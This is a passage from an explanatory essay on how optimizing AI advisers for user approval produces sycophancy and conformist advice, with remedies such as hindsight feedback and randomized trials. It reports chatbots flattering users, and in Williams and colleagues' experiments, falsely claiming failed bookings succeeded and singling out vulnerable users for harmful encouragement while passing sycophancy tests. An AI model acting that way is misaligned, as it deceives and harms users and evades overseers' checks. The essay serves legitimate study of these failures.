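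When β is small, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, so agreement rises if agreeing responses score higher on average than corrections do.

With stronger optimization, a few extreme scores can matter more than the average. Suppose every correction scores 1, while nine in ten agreeing responses score 0 and one in ten is charming enough to score 4. Agreeing responses average 0.4, less than corrections. With weak optimization (β = 0.1), the chatbot's rate of agreement falls from 40% to 39%, but with stronger optimization (β = 1) it rises to 61%. A developer who tested only a lightly trained version would conclude that training was reducing the problem.

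Shapira and colleagues also point out that training has little effect when the original chatbot almost never agrees with the false belief, because p(1 − p) is then close to zero. But this protection weakens as β increases. With scores of 1 and 0 again, a chatbot that originally agrees 2% of the time agrees 5% of the time at β = 1 and 75% of the time at β = 5.

A filter can have the same effect without any training. In best-of-N selection, the chatbot writes N responses and the user sees the one with the highest score. The change in agreement is then

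N · Cov(A, U^(N−1))

where U is the share of original responses that score no higher than the one in question. If every agreeing response outscores every correction, the user sees a correction only when all N responses are corrections. A chatbot that agrees 40% of the time would then appear to agree 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87%, of the time with N = 4.

### Where the reward gap comes from

Reward models usually learn from raters' choices between two responses. In the standard version, the difference between the two scores equals the log-odds that raters prefer one response to the other. If raters choose an agreeing response over a correction 60% of the time, the agreeing response should score ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, higher. Shapira and colleagues average these log-odds over all pairs of one agreeing and one correcting response. They prove that if the reward model can fit the raters' choices exactly, this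 average equals the difference in mean reward between agreeing and correcting responses, so any bias in the raters passes directly into the reward.

Even if raters choose agreement in most comparisons, the reward may not favor it. Suppose they choose agreement 60% of the time over nine in ten corrections, but only 1% of the time over the rest, which are unusually good. Agreement wins 54% of all comparisons, but its average log-odds of winning are −0.09, so the reward slightly favors correction.

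Raters might favor agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses. They didn't test this, but if they are right, rewarding a model for a user's thumbs-up is riskier than rewarding it based on an independent rater's judgment.

They did test how often public reward models favor agreement. They used factual questions in which a user either suggested a wrong answer or challenged the chatbot's answer, and generated 64 agreeing responses and 64 corrections for each prompt. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. As N grew, best-of-N selection increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others. A chatbot trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the version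 it started from.

So the reward models favored correction on most prompts, and optimization made the chatbot more honest on those prompts. The overall effect depends on which prompts users send and how large the reward gaps are in each direction. Because the researchers told the model whether to agree or correct, the 30–40% figure measures how reward models score such responses, not how often users get sycophantic ones.

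The paper's remedy is to subtract a penalty λ from the score of any response that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from rising is

λ = max(0, (1/β) · ln(m₁/m₀))

In the first example, m₁/m₀ is e^β, so λ is 1. This cancels the one-point advantage of agreeing responses, and the chatbot agrees 40% of the time, as it did before training. Of all the policies that are no more sycophantic than the original, this one is closest to what ordinary training would have produced. But the penalty doesn't reduce the original 40%. It also requires a detector that can recognize both the false belief and agreement with it, and a chatbot trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues didn't test the penalty, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman (2024) in which a similar one reduced sycophancy under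 best-of-N selection.

### The same condition for conformist drift

The theorem holds for any behavior that can be scored within fixed limits, so A can represent default advice instead of agreement with a false belief. It then equals 1 when an adviser's suggestion repeats the user's default action. Optimization makes default advice more common whenever Cov(A, e^(βr)) is positive. Under weak optimization, this happens when default advice earns a higher average reward than other advice. If the reward is acceptance, it happens when users accept default advice more often than other advice. Shapira and colleagues don't apply their result this way, but doing so requires no change to the proof.

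Take the four kinds of advice from the earlier invented example. The adviser starts by giving each equally often, and the reward is the probability of acceptance. At β = 5, training changes the mix as follows:

| Advice | Probability of acceptance | Gain if followed | Share before training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the default | 0.95 | 0 | 25% | 73% |
| Small change | 0.70 | 2 | 25% | 21% |
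| Larger change | 0.40 | 5 | 25% | 5% |
| Radical change | 0.10 | 9 | 25% | 1% |

The acceptance rate rises from 54% to 86%, while the average gain falls from 1.08 to 0.40.

In this sense, sycophancy and conformist drift come from the same pressure, but the reward gap has different sources. People may reward agreement because it is pleasant, whereas a doctor may accept a referral because it requires no new skill. In *Pandering to Persuade*, the favored option is the one that is easiest to get accepted. The gap can also be reversed. If clinicians dismiss reminders about things they have already decided to do, default advice receives less reward than other advice, and optimizing for acceptance moves the system away from the default.

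### Do people reward agreement?

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found early evidence that people prefer responses that match the user's beliefs. (This is a different Sharma from the one who studied Amazon's recommendations.) They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses, from a dataset Anthropic had collected to train its chatbots, on 23 features such as truthfulness and empathy. They used these features to predict which response people had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors, though not always the best.

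Any one feature changed the chance that people preferred a response by at most about 6 percentage points. Optimization can magnify even this small effect. If raters choose the response that agrees with them 56% of the time, the reward gap is 0.24. By the formula above, this would raise a 40% rate of agreement to 46% at β = 1 and 88% at β = 10. Other features would partly offset this increase, since raters in the same data also preferred truthful responses.

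Sharma and colleagues also tested the preference model (or reward model) that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. They gave it responses to 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive sycophantic response above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the sycophantic response, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic response higher 45% of the time. Human raters also tended to prefer the explained corrections, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

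Optimizing against this model had mixed results. Some kinds of sycophancy increased during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, including a tendency to praise arguments the user liked. But best-of-N selection made an earlier model less likely to adopt users' wrong answers. One would expect this from a reward that favors agreement on some prompts and correction on others.

Newer research suggests that the bias in preference data is weaker than many people assumed, and depends on who does the rating. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues point out in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) that agreement is often appropriate because the user is often right. They graded how agreeable the preferred and rejected responses were in three datasets, and looked separately at cases where the user was wrong.

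| Dataset | Preferred response was more agreeable | Preferred response was less agreeable | Difference | Difference for invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid crowdworkers) | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (members of the public) | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

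In the most worrying column, the large bias appears only in Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote on the responses they get. This fits the conjecture that people are worse judges of answers to their own questions. But the datasets also differ in their questions and instructions, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train any models on them. Their results are evidence against the claim that people generally prefer to be told they are right, and support a narrower worry about feedback from users discussing their own conduct.

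### What agreeable advice does to people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) studied users of this kind. It first compared 11 chatbots with human advice-givers and found that the chatbots affirmed users' actions 49% more often. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the chatbots sided with the writer 51% of the time. In one example that The Decoder describes, somebody had hung their trash on a tree in a park with no trash cans. The top-voted human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their trash home, while GPT-4o praised the writer's intention to clean up.

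Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in disputes like those on the forum and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

| Experiment | Feeling of being in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
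|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral style | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, reply labeled as human or AI | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The figures compare people who got sycophantic replies with people who got critical ones. The style of the reply and its label made no significant difference to either outcome.

Participants still preferred the sycophantic replies. They rated them about 9% higher in quality, according to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, which covers the first and third experiments. They also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. In the covariance theorem's terms, this is a reward gap in favor of agreement. Optimizing for ratings, trust or return visits would have favored the chatbot that made people less willing to apologize.

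Every group in the experiments received advice, so it is unclear whether the sycophantic chatbot left people worse off than they would have been on their own, or whether it changed little and the critical chatbot helped. The researchers also chose the imagined disputes because GPT-4o had sided with the person in the wrong, so these disputes aren't typical of the situations people seek advice about.

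### Training on feedback from users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, played by a language model. After each round of training, the chatbot talked to more simulated users, and their ratings were used to train it again. The researchers started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe.

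Within a few rounds, the chatbot learned to agree with extreme political views and to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or steal. It also learned to say it had booked a flight when the booking had failed, because users couldn't see the error and gave the reply a thumbs-up.

In these first tests, all the users rewarded bad behavior. The researchers then changed the therapy conversations so that only 2% did. The chatbot learned to recognize these users from background information and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could do this even when that information didn't describe them as gullible.

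An average would hardly reveal such behavior. If 2% of users get harmful replies, the overall share of harmful replies rises by no more than two percentage points, and an A/B test on thumbs-ups would show a gain. The researchers ran standard sycophancy tests on their trained chatbots and often found no increase. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the scores were no different from before training.

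Williams and colleagues also tried using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but began to talk people out of traveling, for example by mentioning the weather.

Since the researchers programmed some users to reward harmful replies, the experiments can't show how many real users do. They do show that a model can learn through training to identify such users and treat them differently. This is an extreme form of the individual kind of conformity. The heart-failure system that Singh and colleagues describe fails in the opposite way, by treating every doctor alike.

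### Sycophancy that doesn't come from approval

Approval can't be the whole explanation, because language models agree with users before anyone trains them on preferences. Sharma and colleagues noticed that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) traced sycophancy through the training of three small models whose developers had released a version from each stage. The stages were pretraining, where a model learns to predict text; instruction tuning, where it imitates example answers to requests; and preference training, where it learns from choices between pairs of responses.

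They gave each version three tests. The table averages their results over the three models:

| Test | After pretraining | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer under pressure | 67.8% | 54.9% | 52.3% | 52.1% |
| Agrees with the user's opinion | 71.7% | 85.4% | 88.5% | 92.9% |
| Validates the user or avoids direct criticism | 47.2% | 78.3% | 78.6% | 78.4% |

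Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The models had acquired most of their sycophancy earlier. One of the largest late increases came from a stage that rewarded one model for answers a program could check, with no human approval. That stage raised the model's agreement with users' opinions by 11.7 points.

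Imitation is a plausible cause of sycophancy. People often reply to those who share their outlook, so a model that predicts text may learn to match the outlook of the text it is continuing. Yang and colleagues didn't test this directly, but they found a pattern of activity inside each model that corresponded to sycophancy and measured how strongly different training examples activated it. The instruction data activated it about as strongly as the preference data, and the models saw 7 to 43 times as many instruction examples. The examples that activated it most strongly tended to contain cheerful language and named characters.

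Even so, approval may have played a larger part than these results suggest. Much of the instruction data was written by other AI models that had themselves been trained on preferences, so it may have passed on some of the effect of human approval. The preferred responses also activated the sycophancy pattern more strongly than the rejected ones in all three model families. And none of the three models was trained on thumbs-up ratings from live users, so the study can't rule out OpenAI's account of GPT-4o. The study is also consistent with the covariance theorem, which describes how optimization changes a model's behavior but not where the original behavior came from.

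Developers can also cause sycophancy while aiming for something else. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, a 2026 paper in *Nature*, reports one example. It compares models' answers to each question with and without a user's mistaken belief in the prompt, to separate sycophancy from ordinary errors.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a similar effect when an AI judge supplied the reward. They asked a language model to write grading instructions for 20 desirable qualities. For "social harmony", the instructions were to reward responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small model trained to pursue these qualities agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases on average, compared with 36.9% when the instructions favored the opposite qualities. The researchers had picked qualities that were likely to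 have this effect, and for 20 random ones the difference sometimes ran the other way. The pressure toward agreement grew as training continued, even though no user accepted or rejected anything in this experiment.

Following instructions too readily is another possible cause. *When helpfulness backfires* tested language models on illogical requests for medical information. The models had the knowledge to recognize the mistake but often complied and produced false information, which the paper attributes to putting helpfulness ahead of honesty and critical reasoning. A model that does this isn't necessarily agreeing with a belief, since it may treat a false premise as part of the task.

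Information about its user can make a chatbot more sycophantic without any further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of the user just before a question. Inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference.

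### Current models

Sycophancy persists, but it doesn't seem to be getting steadily worse. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) covers 102 models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1, and finds no upward trend over time. Every model gave more supporting than opposing considerations, and on average every one agreed with and flattered the people it advised. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports average sycophancy scores of 1.43, 1.83 and 1.48 for three successive generations of Google's Gemini models, so the middle generation was somewhat more sycophantic than the other two.

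If pressure for approval always determined how models behave, newer models should be more sycophantic than older ones. The flat trend could mean that this pressure is weak, or that developers are now counteracting it. OpenAI, for example, said after the GPT-4o episode that it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process.

The size of the problem depends heavily on how researchers define it. An adviser that gives more reasons for a plan than against it may be right if the plan is good. Bhattacharjee and colleagues counted only inappropriate agreement and found rates from 0.18% to 47.88% across their 14 models when the models had no user profile. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites research showing that results change substantially when a user asks a question instead of making an assertion. It also warns that most studies rely on automated judges that nobody has checked against people's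 perception of sycophancy.

### Where the two problems differ

A sycophantic adviser needs a view to agree with. Conformist advice can follow common practice whether or not the user has an opinion, and even against the user's wishes. The two can therefore lead to opposite recommendations:

| Situation | Sycophantic advice | Advice that follows common practice |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor plans to refer a heart patient, as most colleagues do | Refer | Refer |
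| A doctor wants to start the heart drug, but most colleagues refer | Start the drug | Refer |
| A programmer has no opinion about which library to use | No view to agree with | Use the popular library |
| A patient demands a treatment that doctors rarely give | Give the treatment | Refuse |

Medical tests of sycophancy often resemble the last row. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), simulated emergency patients press a chatbot for care that guidelines don't recommend. *MedPRESS* (2026), which tests medical chatbots under patient pressure over several turns, reports that *SycoEval-EM* included 1,875 encounters. It also cites an earlier experiment in which simple challenges such as "Are you sure?" made models reverse 46% of their answers and lowered their accuracy by 17%. A chatbot that gives in to a patient's demand for non-recommended care abandons standard care, so a stronger tendency to follow common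 practice would make it safer. An order recommender that imitates doctors has the opposite weakness of following common practice too closely, which a test like this wouldn't reveal.

Advice that repeats the default action usually leaves people no worse off than before, but sycophantic advice can push an undecided person into a bad choice. In one task from Williams and colleagues, simulated users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it gave the chatbot better ratings afterward, so it learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to go ahead.

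Sycophancy is also easier to detect. Researchers can ask the same question twice, change only the user's stated opinion, and see whether the answer changes. An adviser that tells every doctor to refer the patient, whatever the doctor thinks, would pass that test.

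## What could be measured or rewarded instead of acceptance?

Neither an acceptance rate nor a sycophancy test can show whether advice adds value. Some fixes keep users' responses as the target and try to correct for their flaws. GitHub counts the characters that users accept and keep, Singh and colleagues weight responses by the clinician's capability, and Shapira and colleagues propose a penalty for agreement. Other methods replace users' responses with a target closer to the value that advice adds.

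### Optimizing outcomes when people may refuse

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet start from their mixture, in which a person follows the algorithm's policy to a degree θ and otherwise keeps to the baseline. They then look for the policy π_alg that maximizes

R(θ·π_alg + (1 − θ)·π_base)

where R is the total of all future rewards, with distant ones counting for less. This judges the algorithm by what people will actually do.

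If each decision stands alone and people follow all advice equally often, the best decision is also the best advice, because refusals shrink every possible gain by the same proportion. This changes when one decision leads to another. Here is a version of the paper's example with invented numbers. A doctor's usual treatment is worth 10. A new drug is worth 12 if the doctor then adjusts the dose as advised, and 0 if the doctor adjusts it out of old habit. A doctor who follows each recommendation 80% of the time gets, on average,

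0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0.8 × 12 = 9.68

which is worse than no advice at all. At 90% the average is 10.72. The new drug is the best decision for a doctor who follows the whole plan, but it is the best advice only for doctors who follow more than about 83% of recommendations.

The best adherence-aware policy can't do worse than the baseline, because the algorithm can recommend the baseline itself, and people then follow it whether or not they accept the advice. Finding the best policy is also no harder than ordinary planning. The algorithm weights the consequences of each action by θ and those of the baseline by 1 − θ, combines them, and then plans as if people always complied.

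Grand-Clément and Pauphilet tested this in a simulation where a patient moves between five states of health and may die. In each period the patient gets a low, medium or high dose, and lower doses earn more reward because they are less invasive. A plan that assumes full compliance recommends the low dose in the two healthiest states and the high dose in the other three. The cost of that assumption depends on the default action:

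| Default action | Largest loss from assuming full compliance | Adherence needed for that plan to be the best advice |
|---|---|---|
| Always a low dose | 6.52% | 82% |
| Always a medium dose | 0.97% | 51% |
| Always a high dose | Almost none | 20% |

The mistake causes a large loss when the default undertreats the sickest patients, but very little when it overtreats the healthiest. In another simulation, about when to repair a machine, the loss reached 13.34% when the operator's default was never to repair it.

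The closest thing to a field test is a study in Alibaba's warehouses by Sun and colleagues (2022), which Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite. An algorithm recommended box sizes, and packers often overruled it. The researchers changed the recommendations that packers had more than a 50% chance of overruling. Non-adherence fell by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%. The researchers used a simple adjustment instead of the full optimization, but they measured packing time as well as acceptance.

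The guarantee holds only if the algorithm has the right model of the patient, the baseline and θ. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that developers who are unsure about θ should plan for its lowest plausible value. That protects the next patient, but when adherence is low enough, the best advice is the baseline itself. People then do the same thing whether they follow the advice or ignore it, so nobody can tell which they are doing. The paper calls this a "censorship" problem. A doctor who has since learned to use the new drug could keep getting the old recommendation, so an adviser that optimizes outcomes can still end up with something much like suppression bias.

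### Letting the adviser stay silent

*Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) extends the framework by letting adherence differ from one suggestion to another, as in the earlier example of expected gain. It also lets the adviser "defer", which means saying nothing and leaving the person to their default action.

To discourage unnecessary advice, they subtract a fixed penalty β from the reward each time the adviser speaks. They prove that the best policy then gives a piece of advice only if speaking up and advising optimally from then on is worth at least β more than staying silent to the end. Repeating the default is no longer worthwhile, because it lowers the reward by β and changes nothing else. Developers who find β hard to choose can set a limit instead, such as five pieces of advice per session.

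Chen and colleagues tried this on a small version of the game Flappy Bird, in which a player steers a bird past walls and collects stars. They simulated a greedy player, who went for the stars, and a cautious one, who concentrated on avoiding walls. Both followed 90% of the advice, except for the advice to climb two cells at once, which they followed 70% of the time. With β at 0.3, the adviser spoke mainly where the player's own habits were weak. It gave the greedy player little advice on the stretch with many stars and few walls, and gave the cautious player little on the stretch with many walls.

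Their work also suggests a way around the censorship problem. One of their algorithms starts by assuming that people will follow all advice, and lowers its estimate only as it observes refusals. The estimate stays high for advice it has rarely tried, so the algorithm keeps testing that advice. As a result, some people get advice they are likely to reject. The method also assumes that each person's habits and adherence stay fixed, whereas real users may learn from advice or grow tired of it. All the players in the experiment were simulated.

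### Counting the decisions that change

A simpler reform is to record, before showing the advice, what the user intends to do. If the final decision is the same, the advice didn't change it, even if the user clicked "accept". If the decision is different, someone can check whether it was better than the original plan.

Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, set out the possible results in a table. They use the example of doctors who read scans for cancer with an AI's help. Converted to 1,000 patients, their illustrative figures are:

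| Effect of using the AI | Patients with cancer | Patients without cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor changes from wrong to right | 25 | 90 |
| Doctor changes from right to wrong | 10 | 70 |
| Diagnosis stays the same | 165 | 640 |

The AI leaves 805 diagnoses unchanged, and many of these could be logged as accepted advice. It changes 195, of which 115 are improvements and 80 are new mistakes, so the number of correct diagnoses rises from 765 to 800. If a developer rewarded the AI for each change, the 80 mistakes would be rewarded along with the 115 improvements, so the score has to subtract the harm. The score should also be a total rather than a success rate, because an adviser can raise its success rate by giving advice only in the easiest cases.

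Asking people to decide before they see the advice has drawbacks. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) describes experiments by Buçinca and colleagues that used this and other ways of making people think before relying on an AI. These slightly reduced reliance on wrong recommendations, but they didn't significantly improve performance, and participants liked them least. The recorded choice may also be a poor guide to the default action. Someone who knows that advice is coming may give a careless first answer, and someone who has committed to an answer may be reluctant to abandon it.

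The number of changed decisions can also fall because the advice is working. When Penda Health gave its AI Consult tool to clinicians in Nairobi, the share of their visits that triggered an initial red warning fell from 45% to 35% during the study. Korom and colleagues interpret this as clinicians learning to avoid mistakes before the tool flagged them. A developer who counted only changed decisions would measure a shrinking effect.

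### Withholding advice at random

Random withholding gets around some of these problems. The developer shows the advice to a randomly chosen group, withholds it from another, and compares the outcomes:

value added ≈ average outcome with advice − average outcome without it

The second average estimates what would have happened under the default action. Nobody has to state a first choice. The groups differ only by chance, so sicker patients or more skilled users don't bias the comparison. An ordinary A/B test between two versions of an adviser lacks this baseline because both groups get advice.

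Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, randomly withheld advice from some participants and recorded participants' first choices. Participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed it with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some with nobody. Participants rated the chatbot as much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. But average donations didn't differ statistically significantly: £25.80 with the chatbot, £28.30 with a human and £30.40 without advice.

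If Maier and colleagues had collected only ratings, the chatbot would have looked much better than the human advisers. Its recommendations help explain why it had so little effect. When the researchers asked the model directly 20 times how to split £97, it gave the full amount to charity every time. In conversations where it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. Maier and colleagues conclude that it had accommodated the users' views.

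The chatbot may still have had an effect, since the averages are too imprecise to rule out a drop of several pounds. The group without advice also never stated a first preference, so stating one may have influenced the other two groups. Because there is no correct amount to give to charity, the comparison can show whether advice changed people's decisions but not whether it improved them.

Medicine has clearer standards of success. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes a randomized test of AI Consult with more than 9,600 patients. According to ReachMD, 52 clinicians had the tool and 51 used the same record system without it. Clinicians with the tool wrote better notes and treatment plans. Treatment failed for 2.2% of their patients and 2.0% of the other patients, but the difference was not significant.

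The trial randomized clinicians instead of individual visits. This makes sense if clinicians learn from the tool. If visits were randomized, a clinician who saw a warning on Monday could apply the lesson to a patient on Tuesday whose warning was withheld, and the comparison would underestimate the tool's value.

Another difficulty is that most advice doesn't change people's decisions, so its average effect on outcomes is small. Suppose advice changes 10% of decisions, and each change raises the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points. The groups would then differ by only 2 points. If about half of all outcomes are good, then by a standard calculation a study would need roughly 10,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

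Recording users' first choices would let researchers run this test with far fewer decisions. Suppose the advice differs from the user's first choice in a quarter of cases, and users who see it switch in 40% of those. Researchers could randomize only the cases of disagreement, where the average difference between groups would be 8 points. They would need about 600 cases per group, so roughly 5,000 decisions would be enough, instead of 20,000.

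Those are also the cases where withholding advice is hardest to justify, because the system has reason to think the user is making a mistake. In the earlier Penda study, clinicians in the comparison group never saw the warnings the tool produced about their patients. Kenya's Ministry of Health and an ethics committee, among others, had approved the study. Withholding warnings is defensible when nobody yet knows whether the advice helps and every patient still gets normal care, but it would be much harder to defend for a warning about a known, severe drug allergy. A hospital that has already decided to introduce a tool can instead randomize the order in which clinics receive it, so the comparison lasts only as long as the rollout.

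### Asking later

People often rate advice before they know how it turned out. *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation; Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when they rate it afterward.

Their main setting is a shop with a chatbot. A customer wants a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot has access to each product's features, but the customer has to ask about them. For training, a language model played the customer, chose whether to buy, and compared the service from two chatbots. Under ordinary feedback, it compared them right after deciding, while under hindsight feedback it first learned whether the purchase met the requirement.

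The outcomes were simulated, so no real people had to live with bad purchases. The model that simulates an outcome can do so without access to what the chatbot said. Optimistic talk then can't change the simulated result, so the chatbot gains nothing by raising the customer's hopes.

In one example, the chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. The one trained on hindsight admitted that none of the options had it. Liang and colleagues then tested the two kinds of chatbot on 200 people, who rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement:

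| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

True utility was −1 for buying a product that didn't meet the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and between 0 and 1 for buying a suitable product, with higher values for prices closer to that of the cheapest suitable option. The immediate ratings were almost identical, so an A/B test based on them would have missed a very large difference in how well the chatbots served people.

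The training also carried over somewhat to other tasks, though the differences were small and the models were small and old. On a separate test of sycophancy, where lower is better, the original model scored 0.685, the one trained on immediate feedback 0.700 and the one trained on hindsight feedback 0.667.

Hindsight feedback deals with false promises much better than with conformity. If a customer was already going to buy a good television, a chatbot that recommends the same one will get an excellent hindsight rating without adding any value. In the human study, customers who bought nothing received no further information, so a chatbot that talked somebody out of a good purchase would have escaped criticism. This could reward excessive caution. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that outcomes will be harder to simulate when advice leads to a long chain of events. Predicting the result of a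 career change, for example, is much harder than checking a television's resolution.

Following up with real users measures outcomes without simulating them. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Most had a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had sought advice said they had followed it, and more than 60% had done so even when the stakes were high. But their well-being was no better than the control group's.

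By the standard of acceptance, the advice was very successful. It may still have helped in ways that a general well-being survey can't detect, such as getting someone to see a doctor about a minor problem. Everyone in the trial also talked to a chatbot, so the comparison doesn't show how they would have done without one. And "following advice" was a loose measure, since 59.5% of the people who discussed hobbies also said they had followed the chatbot's advice.

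Surveying users right after a conversation can make an AI's effect on them look worse or better than it turns out to be. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, personal advice temporarily lowered well-being compared with chatting about hobbies, so an immediate survey would have made the advice look harmful. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) followed users over a month of conversations and found that an AI that sought a relationship with them put them in a better mood than one that avoided it, by about 2.5 percentage points. The benefit faded with repeated use, and users' psychosocial health didn't improve.

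Social media platforms can also ask a small sample of users afterward whether a session was worth their time, train a model to predict the answers, and rank posts by the predictions. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, this could distinguish content that is harder to stop viewing from content that stays interesting for longer, which an A/B test on session length can't do.

But surveys have their own biases. Suppose 1,000 people try a feed, 400 dislike it and leave, and 80% of the rest say they are satisfied. A survey of current users would show 80% satisfaction, although only 48% of those who tried the feed are satisfied. Researchers can reduce this error by following up with everyone who started, as Luettgau and colleagues did with about 95% of their participants. A survey also can't show whether people are satisfied because the feed has changed their tastes, as happened to the simulated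 users of Carroll and colleagues. And ranking posts by what users say they want can make a feed more politically like-minded, as Milli and colleagues found.

### Evidence instead of a recommendation

Miller proposes that decision support stop giving a single recommendation. Miller compares two friends with good judgment. Bluster always says what to do and then explains why. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives evidence for and against it. Most decision support resembles Bluster, and Miller argues that it should more often resemble Prudence.

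In the heart-failure case, a conventional system would recommend the SGLT2 inhibitor and explain its benefits. A system built on Miller's plan would wait for the doctor to suggest referral. It might then point out that a cardiologist could review all the patient's drugs, but that the patient would spend weeks without a drug that lowers the risk of hospitalization. If the doctor asked about starting the drug now, the system would use the patient's test results to give the pros and cons of that option too. Because the system would make no recommendation, developers would have no acceptance rate to optimize.

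Miller bases this on research into how experts decide. They tend to use intuition to narrow a problem down to a few likely options, then look for evidence about each. Good decision-makers look for evidence against an option as well as for it. An explanation of a recommendation gives them only evidence for the system's choice and against the other options. Miller also reports that when expert board-game players used an AI assistant, many didn't really engage with its recommendations, and adding explanations made little difference.

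The 2023 paper is a position paper and doesn't test the proposal. In a survey during one of Miller's talks, only three people out of more than 100 preferred Bluster. But that measures how much people like the idea, and in experiments by Buçinca and colleagues, the methods that best protected people from bad advice were the ones they liked least. A proper test would compare the decisions people make when given a recommendation, when given evidence on their own options, and when given no help.

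The most obvious weakness is that users may never ask about the best option. A doctor who doesn't know that a drug exists can't request evidence about it. Miller allows the system to help people narrow their options, but someone then has to decide which options to list, and a list of the most common treatments would again favor prevailing practice.

An AI system can also slant the evidence it presents toward the user's plan, as the models in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* did. Training the system on users' ratings could make this worse. In the donation experiment, participants who saw their adviser as more sycophantic also tended to see it as less manipulative, whether the adviser was human or AI.

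Miller intends the approach for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, when people are accountable for the result and have time to think. A tumor board might have time for it. It would make little sense for a code completion tool, because considering the evidence for each line would take longer than typing it.

### Slow outcomes, unused advice and manipulation

The strongest practical argument for measuring acceptance is that outcomes arrive late and depend on many other things. In the Nairobi trial, a tool that prevented one treatment failure in ten would have lowered the failure rate only from 2.0% to 1.8%. According to Epocrates, detecting modest improvements in such a setting would take more than 100,000 patients. No company could run a trial that large for every new version.

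Developers can use measures that are much faster than waiting for patients to recover, if they check them against outcomes from time to time. For example, independent doctors can judge whether each changed decision was an improvement, without knowing which choice came from the AI. But they may mark down advice because it differs from their own practice, as the panel at Bumrungrad could have done. Decisions they rate as better may also fail to make patients healthier, or may help too rarely for a trial to detect. The results from Nairobi are compatible with either possibility.

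Advice may go unused if designers ignore acceptance altogether. The first version of AI Consult gave feedback only when clinicians clicked a button, and they used it in about 60% of visits. They often ignored feedback that was correct and practical. Penda redesigned the tool to run automatically and interrupt only for serious problems, and actively encouraged clinicians to use it. During testing, many red warnings concerned gaps in the patient's recorded history. Korom and colleagues considered these warnings reasonable, but acting on all of them would have changed how clinicians worked too much, so Penda relaxed the threshold.

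That was a deliberate concession to what clinicians would accept, and it seems to have been worthwhile. Clinicians with the tool still made 32% fewer errors taking patient histories. Penda treated acceptance as a practical constraint and judged the result by the quality of care. The adherence-aware framework takes much the same approach mathematically.

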